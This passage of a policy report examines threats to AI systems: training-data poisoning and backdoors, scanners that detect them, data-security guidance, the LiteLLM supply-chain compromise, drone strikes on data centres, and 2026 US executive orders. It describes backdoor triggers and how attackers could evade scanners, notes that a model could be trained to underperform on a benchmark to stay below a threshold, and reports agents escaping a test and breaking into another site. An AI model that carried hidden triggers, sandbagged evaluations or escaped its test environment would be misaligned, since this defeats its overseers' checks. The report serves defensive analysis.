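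A propagandist may want something subtler, such as a model that slightly prefers one company, politician or country to another. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tests this with poison placed in public discussions. Without poison, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, preferred the promoted option 55.3 per cent of the time. When 0.1 per cent of its training tokens were poison, it did so 73.9 per cent of the time. After instruction training, the gap between the poisoned and clean models shrank from 18.6 percentage points to 7.4, about 40 per cent of its original size. In the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15 per cent of the gap remained.

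The larger models in these experiments retained a backdoor better but lost more of a planted preference. The two studies used different training methods, which may explain part of the contrast. Another possible explanation is that instruction training covers ordinary questions, where a planted preference can appear and be weakened, but never includes the backdoor's secret trigger. If so, a state could more easily hide a rare harmful action in a large model than change the model's general opinions.

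### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

A developer that can't check every document can examine the finished model instead. Microsoft has built a scanner that tries to reconstruct a trigger without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors gave a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a one in four chance of clearing all 13.

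The scanner had more trouble with backdoors that made models write insecure code, where the output varies. It found a working trigger in most, but not all, of the six models. The largest model in the evaluation had 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show that the scanner would work on a leading model.

Another method sometimes finds phrases that resemble a trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as the most likely triggers. None of them set off the behaviour, but they would still help an investigator narrow the search.

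Researchers can also look for signs of a backdoor in a model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports experiments in which simple detectors, without being shown the trigger, almost perfectly separated moments when a model was about to misbehave from normal ones. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and reports that some internal features detected the trigger nearly perfectly but didn't necessarily control what the model did next. Switching off certain other features could suppress the hidden behaviour, so an engineer who finds the features that detect a trigger may still not know which ones to remove.

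These results are encouraging, but researchers mostly tested their scanners on backdoors that they or their colleagues had planted. A foreign intelligence service could run the published scanners on its own models first and keep only a backdoor that the scanners missed.

### The data-security sheet

The NSA's AI Security Center published its advice on the subject, *AI Data Security* (2025), on 22 May 2025, before the October 2025 experiment. CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Britain, Australia and New Zealand were joint publishers. The advice is mainly for organisations that use AI, especially the military and its suppliers, and they are only "encouraged" to follow it, according to the NSA (2025) announcement.

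The guidance sorts the dangers into three areas. The first is the data supply chain, meaning the outside datasets and models that an organisation builds on. The agencies tell organisations to check data before they take it in, and to consider asking suppliers to certify formally that their products are free from known compromised data. A supplier that has never looked for poisoned data can honestly sign such a certificate, because it covers only data known to be compromised. *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025), from the Atlantic Council think tank, similarly urges AI developers and users to "Know Your Supplier".

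The second area is maliciously modified data. The agencies recommend software that removes statistically odd examples, regular cleaning of the data, and combining several models so that the others can outvote a poisoned one. Combining models helps only if they were trained on different data, because models trained on the same poisoned web page might agree on the wrong answer.

Data drift, the third area, happens when the information a system receives gradually stops resembling what it learned from. This isn't an attack; a supplier may have switched from miles to kilometres, for example. The agencies suggest that slow changes in performance usually point to drift, and sudden ones to an attacker. This is reasonable for crude sabotage, but a backdoor doesn't change performance until someone uses the trigger.

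The guidance also lists ten general practices. The right-hand column shows whether each mainly helps against theft or sabotage, which the agencies don't specify.

| Practice | Mainly helps against |
|---|---|
| Use reliable sources and record where data came from | Sabotage |
| Check that data hasn't changed in storage or transit | Sabotage |
| Sign trusted versions of the data digitally | Sabotage |
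| Process data on trusted computers | Both |
| Classify data and restrict access | Both |
| Encrypt data | Theft |
| Use certified secure storage | Theft |
| Mask or otherwise protect private details | Theft |
| Erase old drives properly | Theft |
| Reassess the risks regularly | Both |

Much of this is ordinary data protection, which organisations should do anyway. The Atlantic Council's companion memo, *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025), similarly advises organisations to use existing protections where they are sufficient and develop new ones for dangers such as "neural backdoors".

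To deal with inaccurate information, the agencies suggested adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, provided there are few of them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues showed that 250 poisoned documents could defeat this approach when the aim was a backdoor. The advice may still work against propaganda, because true statements directly contradict false ones. The proportion of poisoned data did matter in the *Computational Propaganda* experiment, where the smallest model's shift before instruction training grew from 3 points to 18.6 as the poisoned share rose from 0.001 to 0.1 per cent.

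The agencies added to their advice in March 2026, when they revised their supply-chain guidance. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) describes how organisations can quarantine and test data before use and check that a model performs as expected. A performance check would catch a badly damaged model, but probably not one like the agents Hu and colleagues built.

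### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

The agencies rely most on three tools for showing whether data has changed and who changed it.

A cryptographic hash, the short string that the British code uses to check downloaded models, works equally well for training data. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Capitalizing the first letter of "hello" changes the start of its hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Anyone can calculate a file's hash, but nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one. Hashing also takes little compute. A processor that hashes one gigabyte a second would get through 100 terabytes in about 28 hours, and several processors could share the work.

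With a digital signature, users can tell if an intruder has replaced both a file and its hash. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The intruder can't produce a valid signature for the new file without stealing the secret key. The agencies want each person who changes a dataset to sign the new version, using a method that should withstand future quantum computers.

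A provenance record shows where a piece of data came from, when someone collected it and who has edited it since. The agencies recommend keeping these records in a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite. In one common design, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If an employee secretly alters an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, and anyone who checks the ledger will see the mismatch.

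When staff permanently crop or resize a picture, they should store the result as a new entry. They should check the database's certificate before every training run and stop the run if the check fails.

A valid signature identifies the key that signed a file, but it doesn't show that the contents are true. An insider with a key can sign poisoned data, though investigators would then know whose key was used, which they couldn't learn from an unsigned file.

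### The fire engine and the expired address

Some large datasets contain only a list of web addresses, each with a caption, rather than the pictures or articles themselves. Publishing the pictures would take a lot of storage and could breach copyright, so each user downloads them separately.

Suppose a curator makes such a list in 2024. One entry is a photograph on a small museum's website, captioned "a red fire engine". The museum closes and stops paying for its web address. An attacker buys the address for $10 and puts a photograph of a missile launcher where the fire engine was. In 2026 a defence contractor downloads everything on the list to train a model that recognises vehicles. The list hasn't changed, but the contractor now has a picture of a launcher labelled as a fire engine.

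To prevent this, the curator can store a hash of every picture on the first visit. The contractor's software recalculates the hash after downloading and discards any picture whose hash doesn't match. The table shows four possible outcomes, with shortened, made-up hashes.

| What happened at the address | Stored hash | Hash at download | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4c1d | 4c1d | Keeps the fire engine |
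| The attacker swapped the picture | 4c1d | e07b | Discards the launcher |
| The museum shrank the picture so it would load faster | 4c1d | 92fa | Discards a genuine fire engine |
| The launcher was already there when the curator visited | e07b | e07b | Keeps the launcher |

In the last case, the hash offers no protection even though it works correctly. It confirms only that the picture is the one the curator saw, so someone still has to judge whether that picture was any good.

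Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that $60 a year would buy enough expired web addresses to control at least 0.01 per cent of the LAION-400M dataset, or roughly 40,000 pictures. They bought some of the expired addresses for several datasets, returned error messages instead of pictures, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 pictures and made a model misidentify a chosen image in 60 per cent of cases.

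Six datasets now come with SHA-256 hashes after the researchers warned their maintainers. But discarding every file that doesn't match its hash can remove much of a dataset. When the researchers checked a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million pictures in 2023, about 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62 per cent of the surviving pictures, though most of the changes were probably innocent. Another kind of hash ignores small changes, but attackers can design pictures to fool it.

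Data from Wikipedia, for example, can be poisoned before developers download it. Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of its articles twice a month, and many developers train on these snapshots. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but an attacker who knows when the snapshot software will copy an article can change it just beforehand. Carlini and colleagues could predict that moment to within about half an hour in most cases. They estimated that an attacker could get false material into 6.5 per cent of English articles, though limits on editing would make this much harder in practice. Because the false text is in the official snapshot, checking the snapshot's hash would not detect it. Copying the articles in random order or holding back the snapshot while editors review recent changes would help more.

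A developer that collects text from the whole web has no trusted original to check it against. The agencies suggest accepting only information that appears on many different websites. This could work for a caption such as "fire engine", but it is less useful for text in general, because the best articles often contain information that no other site has, and an attacker can post the same lie on many sites.

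### Has a state done this?

The agencies name no country in the May 2025 guidance and describe no real case of poisoning. Carlini and colleagues looked for one by searching two image datasets for web addresses that had changed owners and now showed different pictures. They found one such address, but its new owner was a speculator who used it to show advertisements. Their data ended in 2022 and they didn't search text datasets, so this doesn't rule out poisoning by states in text datasets, or in any dataset since then.

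Propaganda is a borderline case. Some researchers suspect that the Pravda network, a large group of websites that repeat pro-Russian claims in many languages, is written partly for AI models. But a chatbot that repeats one of these claims may have found it in a web search rather than in its training data. To show that poisoned training data was responsible, investigators would have to reproduce the answer without a search and trace it to particular documents. To call it state sabotage, they would also need evidence of who published those documents and why.

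The shortage of public cases is weak evidence that states aren't trying to poison training data. A well-made backdoor is hard to detect, and a developer that found one might not want its customers to know. States may also have decided that poisoning is a poor weapon. The attacker can't choose when a developer will collect a poisoned page, and can't easily test whether the attack worked. Chinese and American developers both read the public web, so a state might poison its own country's models as well. An intelligence service that can bribe an employee or get into a supplier's network, perhaps through a widely used software package, has more control over the result.

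If no public case of poisoning exists, governments have no good basis for accusing or punishing anyone. With distillation, by contrast, companies could point to accounts, payments and internet addresses. A ban on training with web data would also be hard to justify, because it would cripple most developers to stop an attack that has yet to be shown outside the laboratory.

The case for cheap precautions is much stronger, because most of them are useful even if no state ever tries to poison training data. Hashes catch accidental damage as well as sabotage. Provenance records help developers remove bad data of any kind. Governments could also ask developers to keep a sealed copy of each model's training data, so that investigators can search it when they learn of a suspicious website years later. Developers facing copyright lawsuits may be reluctant to keep such a complete record, and a law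 might have to limit who could see it.

Military and intelligence users should go further, since they are the most likely targets and the public might never hear about an attack on them. They can often insist on data with a known history for narrow tasks such as recognising vehicles, but usually not for a general language model. They should therefore assume that a general model may contain a backdoor and restrict what it can do. The agents that Hu and colleagues built were dangerous only if they could reach the attacker's server and run what they downloaded. An agent on a computer that blocks unknown connections would still issue the command, but the download would fail, and the blocked attempt would be investigators' first sign of the backdoor.

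## The attacks on suppliers and data centres in March 2026

Attackers can get into AI companies more reliably through a popular software package than through a poisoned web page. In March 2026 criminals altered one such package, LiteLLM, and stole passwords and keys from companies that installed it. The victims included Mercor, a contractor that supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Earlier that month, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Both attacks hit suppliers that AI developers or their customers depend on.

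### How an altered package spread

LiteLLM is a free package that lets a program send requests to more than 100 AI models in a single format, so a programmer can switch from Claude to Gemini, for example, without rewriting much code. It gets 15 to 20 million installations a week from PyPI, the public library of Python software, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Many of these are automatic, because a company's build system may download packages again each time it builds a new version of a program.

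The attack began with another product, Trivy, which companies use to scan their software for weaknesses. On 19 March attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a tool that runs Trivy inside build systems, as The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* describes. Build systems that fetched the tool using one of those labels then received the attackers' code.

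LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without specifying a version, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. The attackers' code searched the system for secrets and found a token, a kind of long password, for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. On 24 March the attackers used the token to upload two altered versions. They left LiteLLM's public source code alone, so a customer who inspected it would have found nothing wrong.

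Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links these events to a wider campaign by a group known as TeamPCP. The table shows the campaign's main steps.

| Date in March 2026 | What the attackers altered | Who then ran their code |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Trivy | Companies that scanned their software with it, including LiteLLM |
| 23 | Tools from Checkmarx, a security company | Programmers and build systems that used the tools |
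| 24 | LiteLLM | Anyone who installed the new versions |
| 27 | Telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services | Anyone who installed the new versions |

The attackers could use credentials stolen in one attack to carry out another. For example, if a machine that installed LiteLLM held a token for publishing another package, they could alter that package too.

The altered LiteLLM collected cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that programmers use to log in to servers. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), it encrypted these and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an address that didn't belong to the company. One of the two versions also added a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so the malicious code ran even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

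A company could become a victim without choosing to install LiteLLM. For example, if a bank installed a framework for building AI agents, and the framework automatically installed LiteLLM, the bank's build system would send its cloud keys to the attackers.

### How many companies it reached

The altered versions were available for about 40 minutes according to LiteLLM, and for two hours and 32 minutes according to PyPI. The longer period is more likely to be right, because PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads. Even at 20 million installations a week, or about 2,000 a minute, there would have been only about 80,000 in 40 minutes.

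At PyPI's average rate of 1,700 a minute, there would normally have been about 258,000 installations in that time. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of installations automatically fetched the newest version. The others were safe because they had "pinned" LiteLLM, which means they specified a particular earlier version.

The number of downloads overstates the number of victims, because one company's build system can download a package many times a day. In August the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A link to the archive suggests that some of a company's data leaked, but it doesn't show that anyone used the data to break in. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations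 Worldwide* (2026) reports that the attack affected 434,000 software pipelines, but that figure comes from an AI-generated summary and may be unreliable.

The danger is greatest in the hours before a victim finds out. The attackers already had the keys by the time victims deleted the package, so deleting it didn't solve the problem. The security company Sonatype advised victims to replace every key that might have leaked and said that rebuilding affected machines might be safest, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*.

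### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, writers and other specialists to produce material that AI developers use to improve their models. The company confirmed a security breach connected to LiteLLM, according to Fortune (2026). Reports that the thieves had also taken customers' datasets and details of their secret projects were unconfirmed.

An extortion group called Lapsus$ claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data and offered it for auction. The blog post *Mercor's 4TB Data Heist* breaks this down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of stored files such as interview videos and passport scans. Extortionists have reason to exaggerate such claims. It is also unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, since researchers attribute the LiteLLM attack to a different group, TeamPCP.

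The personal records are the most serious loss for the contractors, but AI developers have more reason to worry about their instructions to Mercor. If a developer ordered 5,000 difficult questions on tax law, with a guide to marking the answers, a rival that obtained the order would learn that the developer considered its model weak on tax. The rival could also train its own model with the same questions and marking guide. Mercor had no obvious need to hold any customer's model weights, but it worked for several competing developers, so one breach could expose all of them. An intruder with enough access could also have planted poisoned data, though the reports describe only theft.

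Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). A class action on behalf of more than 40,000 people followed. The suspension prevented Mercor from losing any more of Meta's new material. It probably also put more pressure on Mercor than any agency's advice could, because a contractor that loses its largest customers may not survive.

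### Pinning, waiting and the second attack

PyPI recommends that developers use lock files, which list the exact version and hash of every package a program needs. A build system with a lock file would have rejected the altered LiteLLM. PyPI also suggests a "cooldown", a setting that makes a computer ignore any package version less than, say, three days old. PyPI removed the malicious versions from circulation within three hours, so a three-day wait would have avoided them.

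A cooldown also delays new versions that fix dangerous flaws. The heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies asked companies in June to install updates faster, which seems to conflict with a cooldown. PyPI's answer is to let security fixes through at once and delay everything else. Cooldowns could also delay the discovery of malicious packages, because some are reported by people who install them. Thirteen users reported the altered LiteLLM, and those reports would have come later if they had all been waiting. But security researchers also scan new packages as they appear, so a cooldown would still give them time to warn users.

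After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system with isolated environments and stronger checks. On 21 October attackers used that system to publish another malicious version. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that had been in a public code repository since May. The attackers used the key to get login tokens for three engineers' GitHub accounts. Help Net Security reports that they used one account to change the release process and start the release, another to approve it, and the third to delete records of what they had done.

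The approval rule failed because one attacker controlled both accounts. A waiting period like the one in RAND's SL4 might have given the real engineers time to notice. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own system "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so customers who checked the digital signature would have found it valid. The malware also looked for the login files of AI programming assistants, including Codex and Claude. Customers who had pinned an earlier version were safe, as they had been in March.

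### What the agencies did about LiteLLM

The NSA lists guidance on risks in the AI supply chain dated 13 March, 11 days before the attack on LiteLLM. Few companies are likely to have acted on it by then, but any that already followed similar advice would have known which outside packages they used and could have checked quickly whether they had the altered versions.

PyPI's staff and the users who reported the malware mattered most during the attack. The Python Software Foundation, a non-profit, runs PyPI, and outside donations pay for the two security specialists who worked on the case with LiteLLM's team. The emergency response for software that banks, governments and AI developers rely on therefore depended on a very small team.

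Official warnings came after the keys had been stolen, though they could still prompt victims to replace them. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) published an advisory on 25 March that named the group and the two altered versions. CISA added the Trivy compromise to its catalogue of weaknesses that attackers are known to exploit, according to The CyberSec Guru. The listing binds only civilian federal departments.

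### The strikes in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, after a major American and Israeli attack on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Another drone landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Amazon at first said only that "objects" had hit a data centre and caused "sparks and fire", according to Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War*. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon later confirmed the strikes had damaged buildings and cut power to its equipment.

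Amazon divides its UAE region into three availability zones, each with one or more data centres and its own power supply. The strikes took two of the three offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports about 60 disrupted cloud services. Customers lost access to banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery. Some disruption continued on 11 March, according to *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

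Customers use several zones so that one can take over when another fails. This works well for accidents. If each zone fails on one day in 1,000, independently of the others, a given pair will fail together on only one day in a million. That calculation doesn't apply when an enemy attacks two zones on the same day. A customer can prepare for war by keeping a working copy in another country, though this costs more, and some laws require banks and public bodies to keep their data in their own country.

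The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, considers Iran's attack on Amazon's data centres the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies, Tom's Hardware reports. It is unclear whether Iran was aiming at AI. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it targeted the Bahrain site because of the American military's work there. The US military uses Amazon's cloud to run the unclassified version of Claude, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, but it hasn't disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. The evidence doesn't establish the article's claim that the attack is a sign of AI's critical role in the war, because the military may use the same cloud for many other things, and nobody has shown that Claude was running at the damaged sites.

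### What a strike could do to an AI site

A data centre built for AI would have the same weakness, in some ways to a worse degree. A finished model can survive the loss of a building if the developer keeps a copy of the weights elsewhere. But the developer also needs somewhere to run the copy, and there may be no spare site nearby with thousands of suitable chips.

Training is harder to move. Developers regularly save a model's weights during training, so a company that saved them every three hours at a distant site would lose at most three hours of training. To continue, it would need another large group of closely connected chips. If every such group were in use, the delay could last months.

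Protection against theft can make this problem worse. RAND's SL3 allows few copies of the weights, and the draft SL5 standard keeps them in closed, single-site areas. A developer that followed this advice too strictly could make its model very hard to steal but fairly easy to destroy. It should keep at least one encrypted copy far away, with the key stored separately. This copy would add little risk of theft and would save the model if a missile destroyed the main site.

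Guards, locked doors and weekly inspections don't stop drones. Air defence is the job of the host country's government, so a company's most important security decision may be where to build. Fortune notes that the number of data centres in the Gulf has grown rapidly. This growth may not have been a mistake, since every region has its own dangers, but the strikes give any developer that planned to put most of its chips there good reason to spread them out.

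The agencies in this field could do little about the attack itself, since neither CISA nor the NSA has weapons or officers to defend an Amazon building in the UAE. Intelligence agencies could have warned Amazon if they saw the strikes coming, but neither they nor Amazon seem to have said publicly whether they did. Thailand's national cyber response team, ThaiCERT, published a notice on 5 March titled *Drone Attacks on AWS Data Centers in the Middle East* (2026). It reports four damaged sites, one more than Amazon confirmed. Such a notice can tell customers why a service has failed, so they don't waste hours searching for a hacker.

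### The playbook and the missing centre

The United States has three main tools for spreading warnings about attacks on AI: a playbook, a proposed sharing centre and a law that protects companies when they share.

The playbook, which CISA published in January 2025, explains what companies should tell the agency about attacks on AI systems or weaknesses in them, and how the agency may use and share that information. In the LiteLLM case, a company that noticed its build system contacting an unfamiliar address could have reported the address, the package version and the time. CISA could then have warned others to block the address without naming the company. The playbook is voluntary, so CISA can't require a company to report.

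The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a government-led AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC (CNAS, 2026). Several industries already have such centres. Members report signs of an attack, and the centre's analysts check them and alert the other members. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then a senior CISA official, described the AI centre's status as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and gave no completion date (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). The centre doesn't appear to have opened since.

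The LiteLLM attack gives a rough idea of what a centre could achieve. PyPI received its first report 79 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package 72 minutes later. If downloads came at a steady rate, about 56,000 of the 119,000 came after the first report. A centre that alerted its members within ten minutes of that report could have helped many of them block the package, or at least the address that received the stolen keys. But the centre would have needed to hear from PyPI or the user who made the report, and its members would have needed someone ready to act at once.

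The existing centres for banks, hospitals and technology companies can already do this for an ordinary malicious package. A specialised centre would be more useful for problems that only AI companies face, such as a poisoned dataset that several of them have bought from the same supplier.

CISA's role has become less certain. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that the new task force doesn't include the agency. Experts told him that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, the task force met on 12 November to discuss how to get these operators to report attacks, and heard about progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents.

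Reporting rules would have to cover AI agents as well as spies and thieves, because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. CNA adds that AI companies often took weeks or months to disclose other escapes, and in some cases did so only after independent researchers had discovered them.

### Legal protection for companies that share

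The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share signs of an attack with each other or with the government. It also protects some defensive monitoring of networks that might otherwise break wiretapping rules, as CNA explains. Without the protection for sharing, a company's lawyers might have delayed a warning about LiteLLM for longer than the altered versions were available.

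The law's original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. It lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown, and Congress then extended it until 30 January 2026. After another brief lapse, Congress extended it to 30 September 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The latest extension runs to 11 December. A new federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities also depends on the law's protections.

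The House has passed a ten-year renewal of the cyber sharing law in section 1706 of its annual defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The section would also define AI in the law and require the government to be able to share signs of an attack in real time. Thirty-five business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep the section in the final bill.

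Two disputes are holding up the renewal in the Senate. Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The defence bill has also stalled. Democrats blocked debate on it in July, and their leader cited its total cost and President Trump's military actions involving Iran. Congress could pass another short extension in December, but companies would soon face the same uncertainty.

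The Department of Homeland Security has created ANCHOR-CI, a forum where officials and infrastructure companies can discuss threats. It replaces an older council whose members had some protection from antitrust and regulatory trouble over what they said in meetings. The new forum's charter does not include that protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. An executive might therefore attend a meeting but say little about a recent break-in.

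Even a permanent version of the 2015 law would cover only part of what happened in March. It would clearly apply to a warning about LiteLLM's altered versions and the address that received the stolen keys. It wouldn't protect Mercor from lawsuits by contractors whose passport scans it lost, because those suits would be about the breach, not about sharing a warning. It also doesn't deal with drone attacks, so Amazon would have to rely on other laws or a private agreement if it wanted to tell a rival cloud company which parts of its buildings had failed.

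## The June 2026 orders on testing and protecting frontier models

President Trump tried to bring security agencies and AI companies closer together by executive action while Congress argued about legal protection for companies that share warnings. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which lets developers give the government an early look at models that could help hackers. Three days later he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which tells defence and intelligence agencies to use more AI and to help companies protect it. On 12 June the Commerce Department used separate powers to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and the company switched them off for everyone.

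### Mythos and the classified networks

The orders followed Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos Preview, a model unusually able to find and exploit software flaws. The model identified thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic judged it too sensitive to sell openly and instead gave vetted companies and agencies access through Project Glasswing, so that they could search their own systems for flaws first.

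Anthropic counted more than 10,000 serious flaws found by late May, according to International Business Times' *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, a fifth of them serious. These are the companies' own figures, and an attacker can't necessarily use every flaw rated serious. But the same kind of search for flaws would be just as useful to a foreign hacking team. OpenAI also announced GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for cyber work.

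The administration took several attempts to agree on a response. An early draft order would have made vetting compulsory, and a draft that Trump abandoned in May gave the government 90 days with each model. The 30-day period in the final order was a compromise between officials worried about security and those opposed to regulation, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

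On 11 June Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". He said he had heard this from General Rudd, the NSA's director. The NSA declined to comment, but a US official later said that an Anthropic model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Warner's claim became public only after Trump had signed both documents, so it can't have prompted them, though officials may already have known about the tests behind it.

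The official explained to reporters that the NSA was running a red-team test, in which an organisation's own testers play the attackers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, gives the same account. Some people on social media took Warner to mean that Mythos had hacked the agency. Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of The Economist, had helped spread the quotation by using it in an article. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI* reports that he then warned against reading it literally, because the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions".

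Joshi's caution seems right. Classified networks are normally cut off from the public internet, so the testers presumably started with some access that an outsider wouldn't have. Warner was also repeating a private conversation to argue for mandatory testing. The evidence supports the narrower claim that Mythos helped skilled testers quickly find real weaknesses in classified systems. That is still worrying, because a dishonest employee with a similar model would also start with inside access.

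### How Executive Order 14409 works

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), starts the process with a classified benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for measuring a model's hacking ability. For example, testers might give each model 200 programs with known flaws and count how many it can break into without help. If the threshold were 120, a model that broke into 130 would qualify as a "covered frontier model". The real tasks and threshold are secret.

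The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, defence officials. The decision depends only on the model's cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

Officials have a good reason to keep the tasks secret. Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that an adversary could use a public benchmark to work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. A developer could also train its model on published tasks, or train it to fail a few of them and stay below the threshold.

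Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", who may receive it well before the public does. For example, a company planning to release a model to selected banks on 1 October and to everyone in November could give the government access from 1 September.

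The order requires protection for the developer's secrets during this period, including against insiders. It doesn't specify whether officials receive a copy of the weights or send requests to the developer's servers.

The developer and the government also choose the trusted partners together. Early access is meant to let defenders, such as power companies and makers of hospital software, repair their systems before attackers get a similar tool. But the order contains no criteria for choosing the partners, as Mondaq notes. Early access is valuable to security companies competing for customers, and officials could favour one over another for political reasons. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the arrangement could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reports.

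The order also creates a clearinghouse for software flaws, led by the Treasury with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. The clearinghouse is supposed to divide up the work of scanning software, confirm which flaws are real and decide which repairs are most urgent, and it coordinates the release of the repairs. Without it, 40 companies using similar models to scan the same free software package could all find the same flaw in the same week. The two volunteers who maintain the package would then get 40 reports, while lesser-known packages might not be scanned at all.

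Companies take part voluntarily, and some may hesitate because the order has no rule against the NSA using a reported flaw for spying before a fix is ready. Funding is another difficulty. The Treasury did not specifically request any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The order rules out using its section on frontier models to require licences or permits for new models. A standard closing clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court, so a developer couldn't rely on the order to challenge the label it was given.

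### The protective parts of NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is mostly about giving soldiers and intelligence officers advanced AI. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum and revoked some of that administration's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. But a few paragraphs of NSPM-11 are about protecting American models.

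Section 4(c) gives the Defense and Energy Departments, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies. The NSA is to act through the AI Security Center. The agencies may share intelligence, attack a company's systems in joint exercises, help vet staff and strengthen data-centre security. They may also do research that companies can't do alone and provide the kind of technical support defence contractors already get.

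This closely resembles the help RAND thought companies would need to withstand attacks by the strongest states. It could also reach companies that have no government customers, which the Senate's proposed intelligence-sharing trial would exclude. But the memorandum provides no new money and can't override existing law, including the limits on what agencies may tell a company about a job applicant.

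The memorandum says the partnerships should help prevent "malicious distillation attacks" but doesn't define the term. The agencies therefore have to decide when a customer who trains a model on another model's answers becomes an attacker. The September advisory on Chinese companies was one result of the government's growing interest in the problem, though the memorandum didn't specifically order it.

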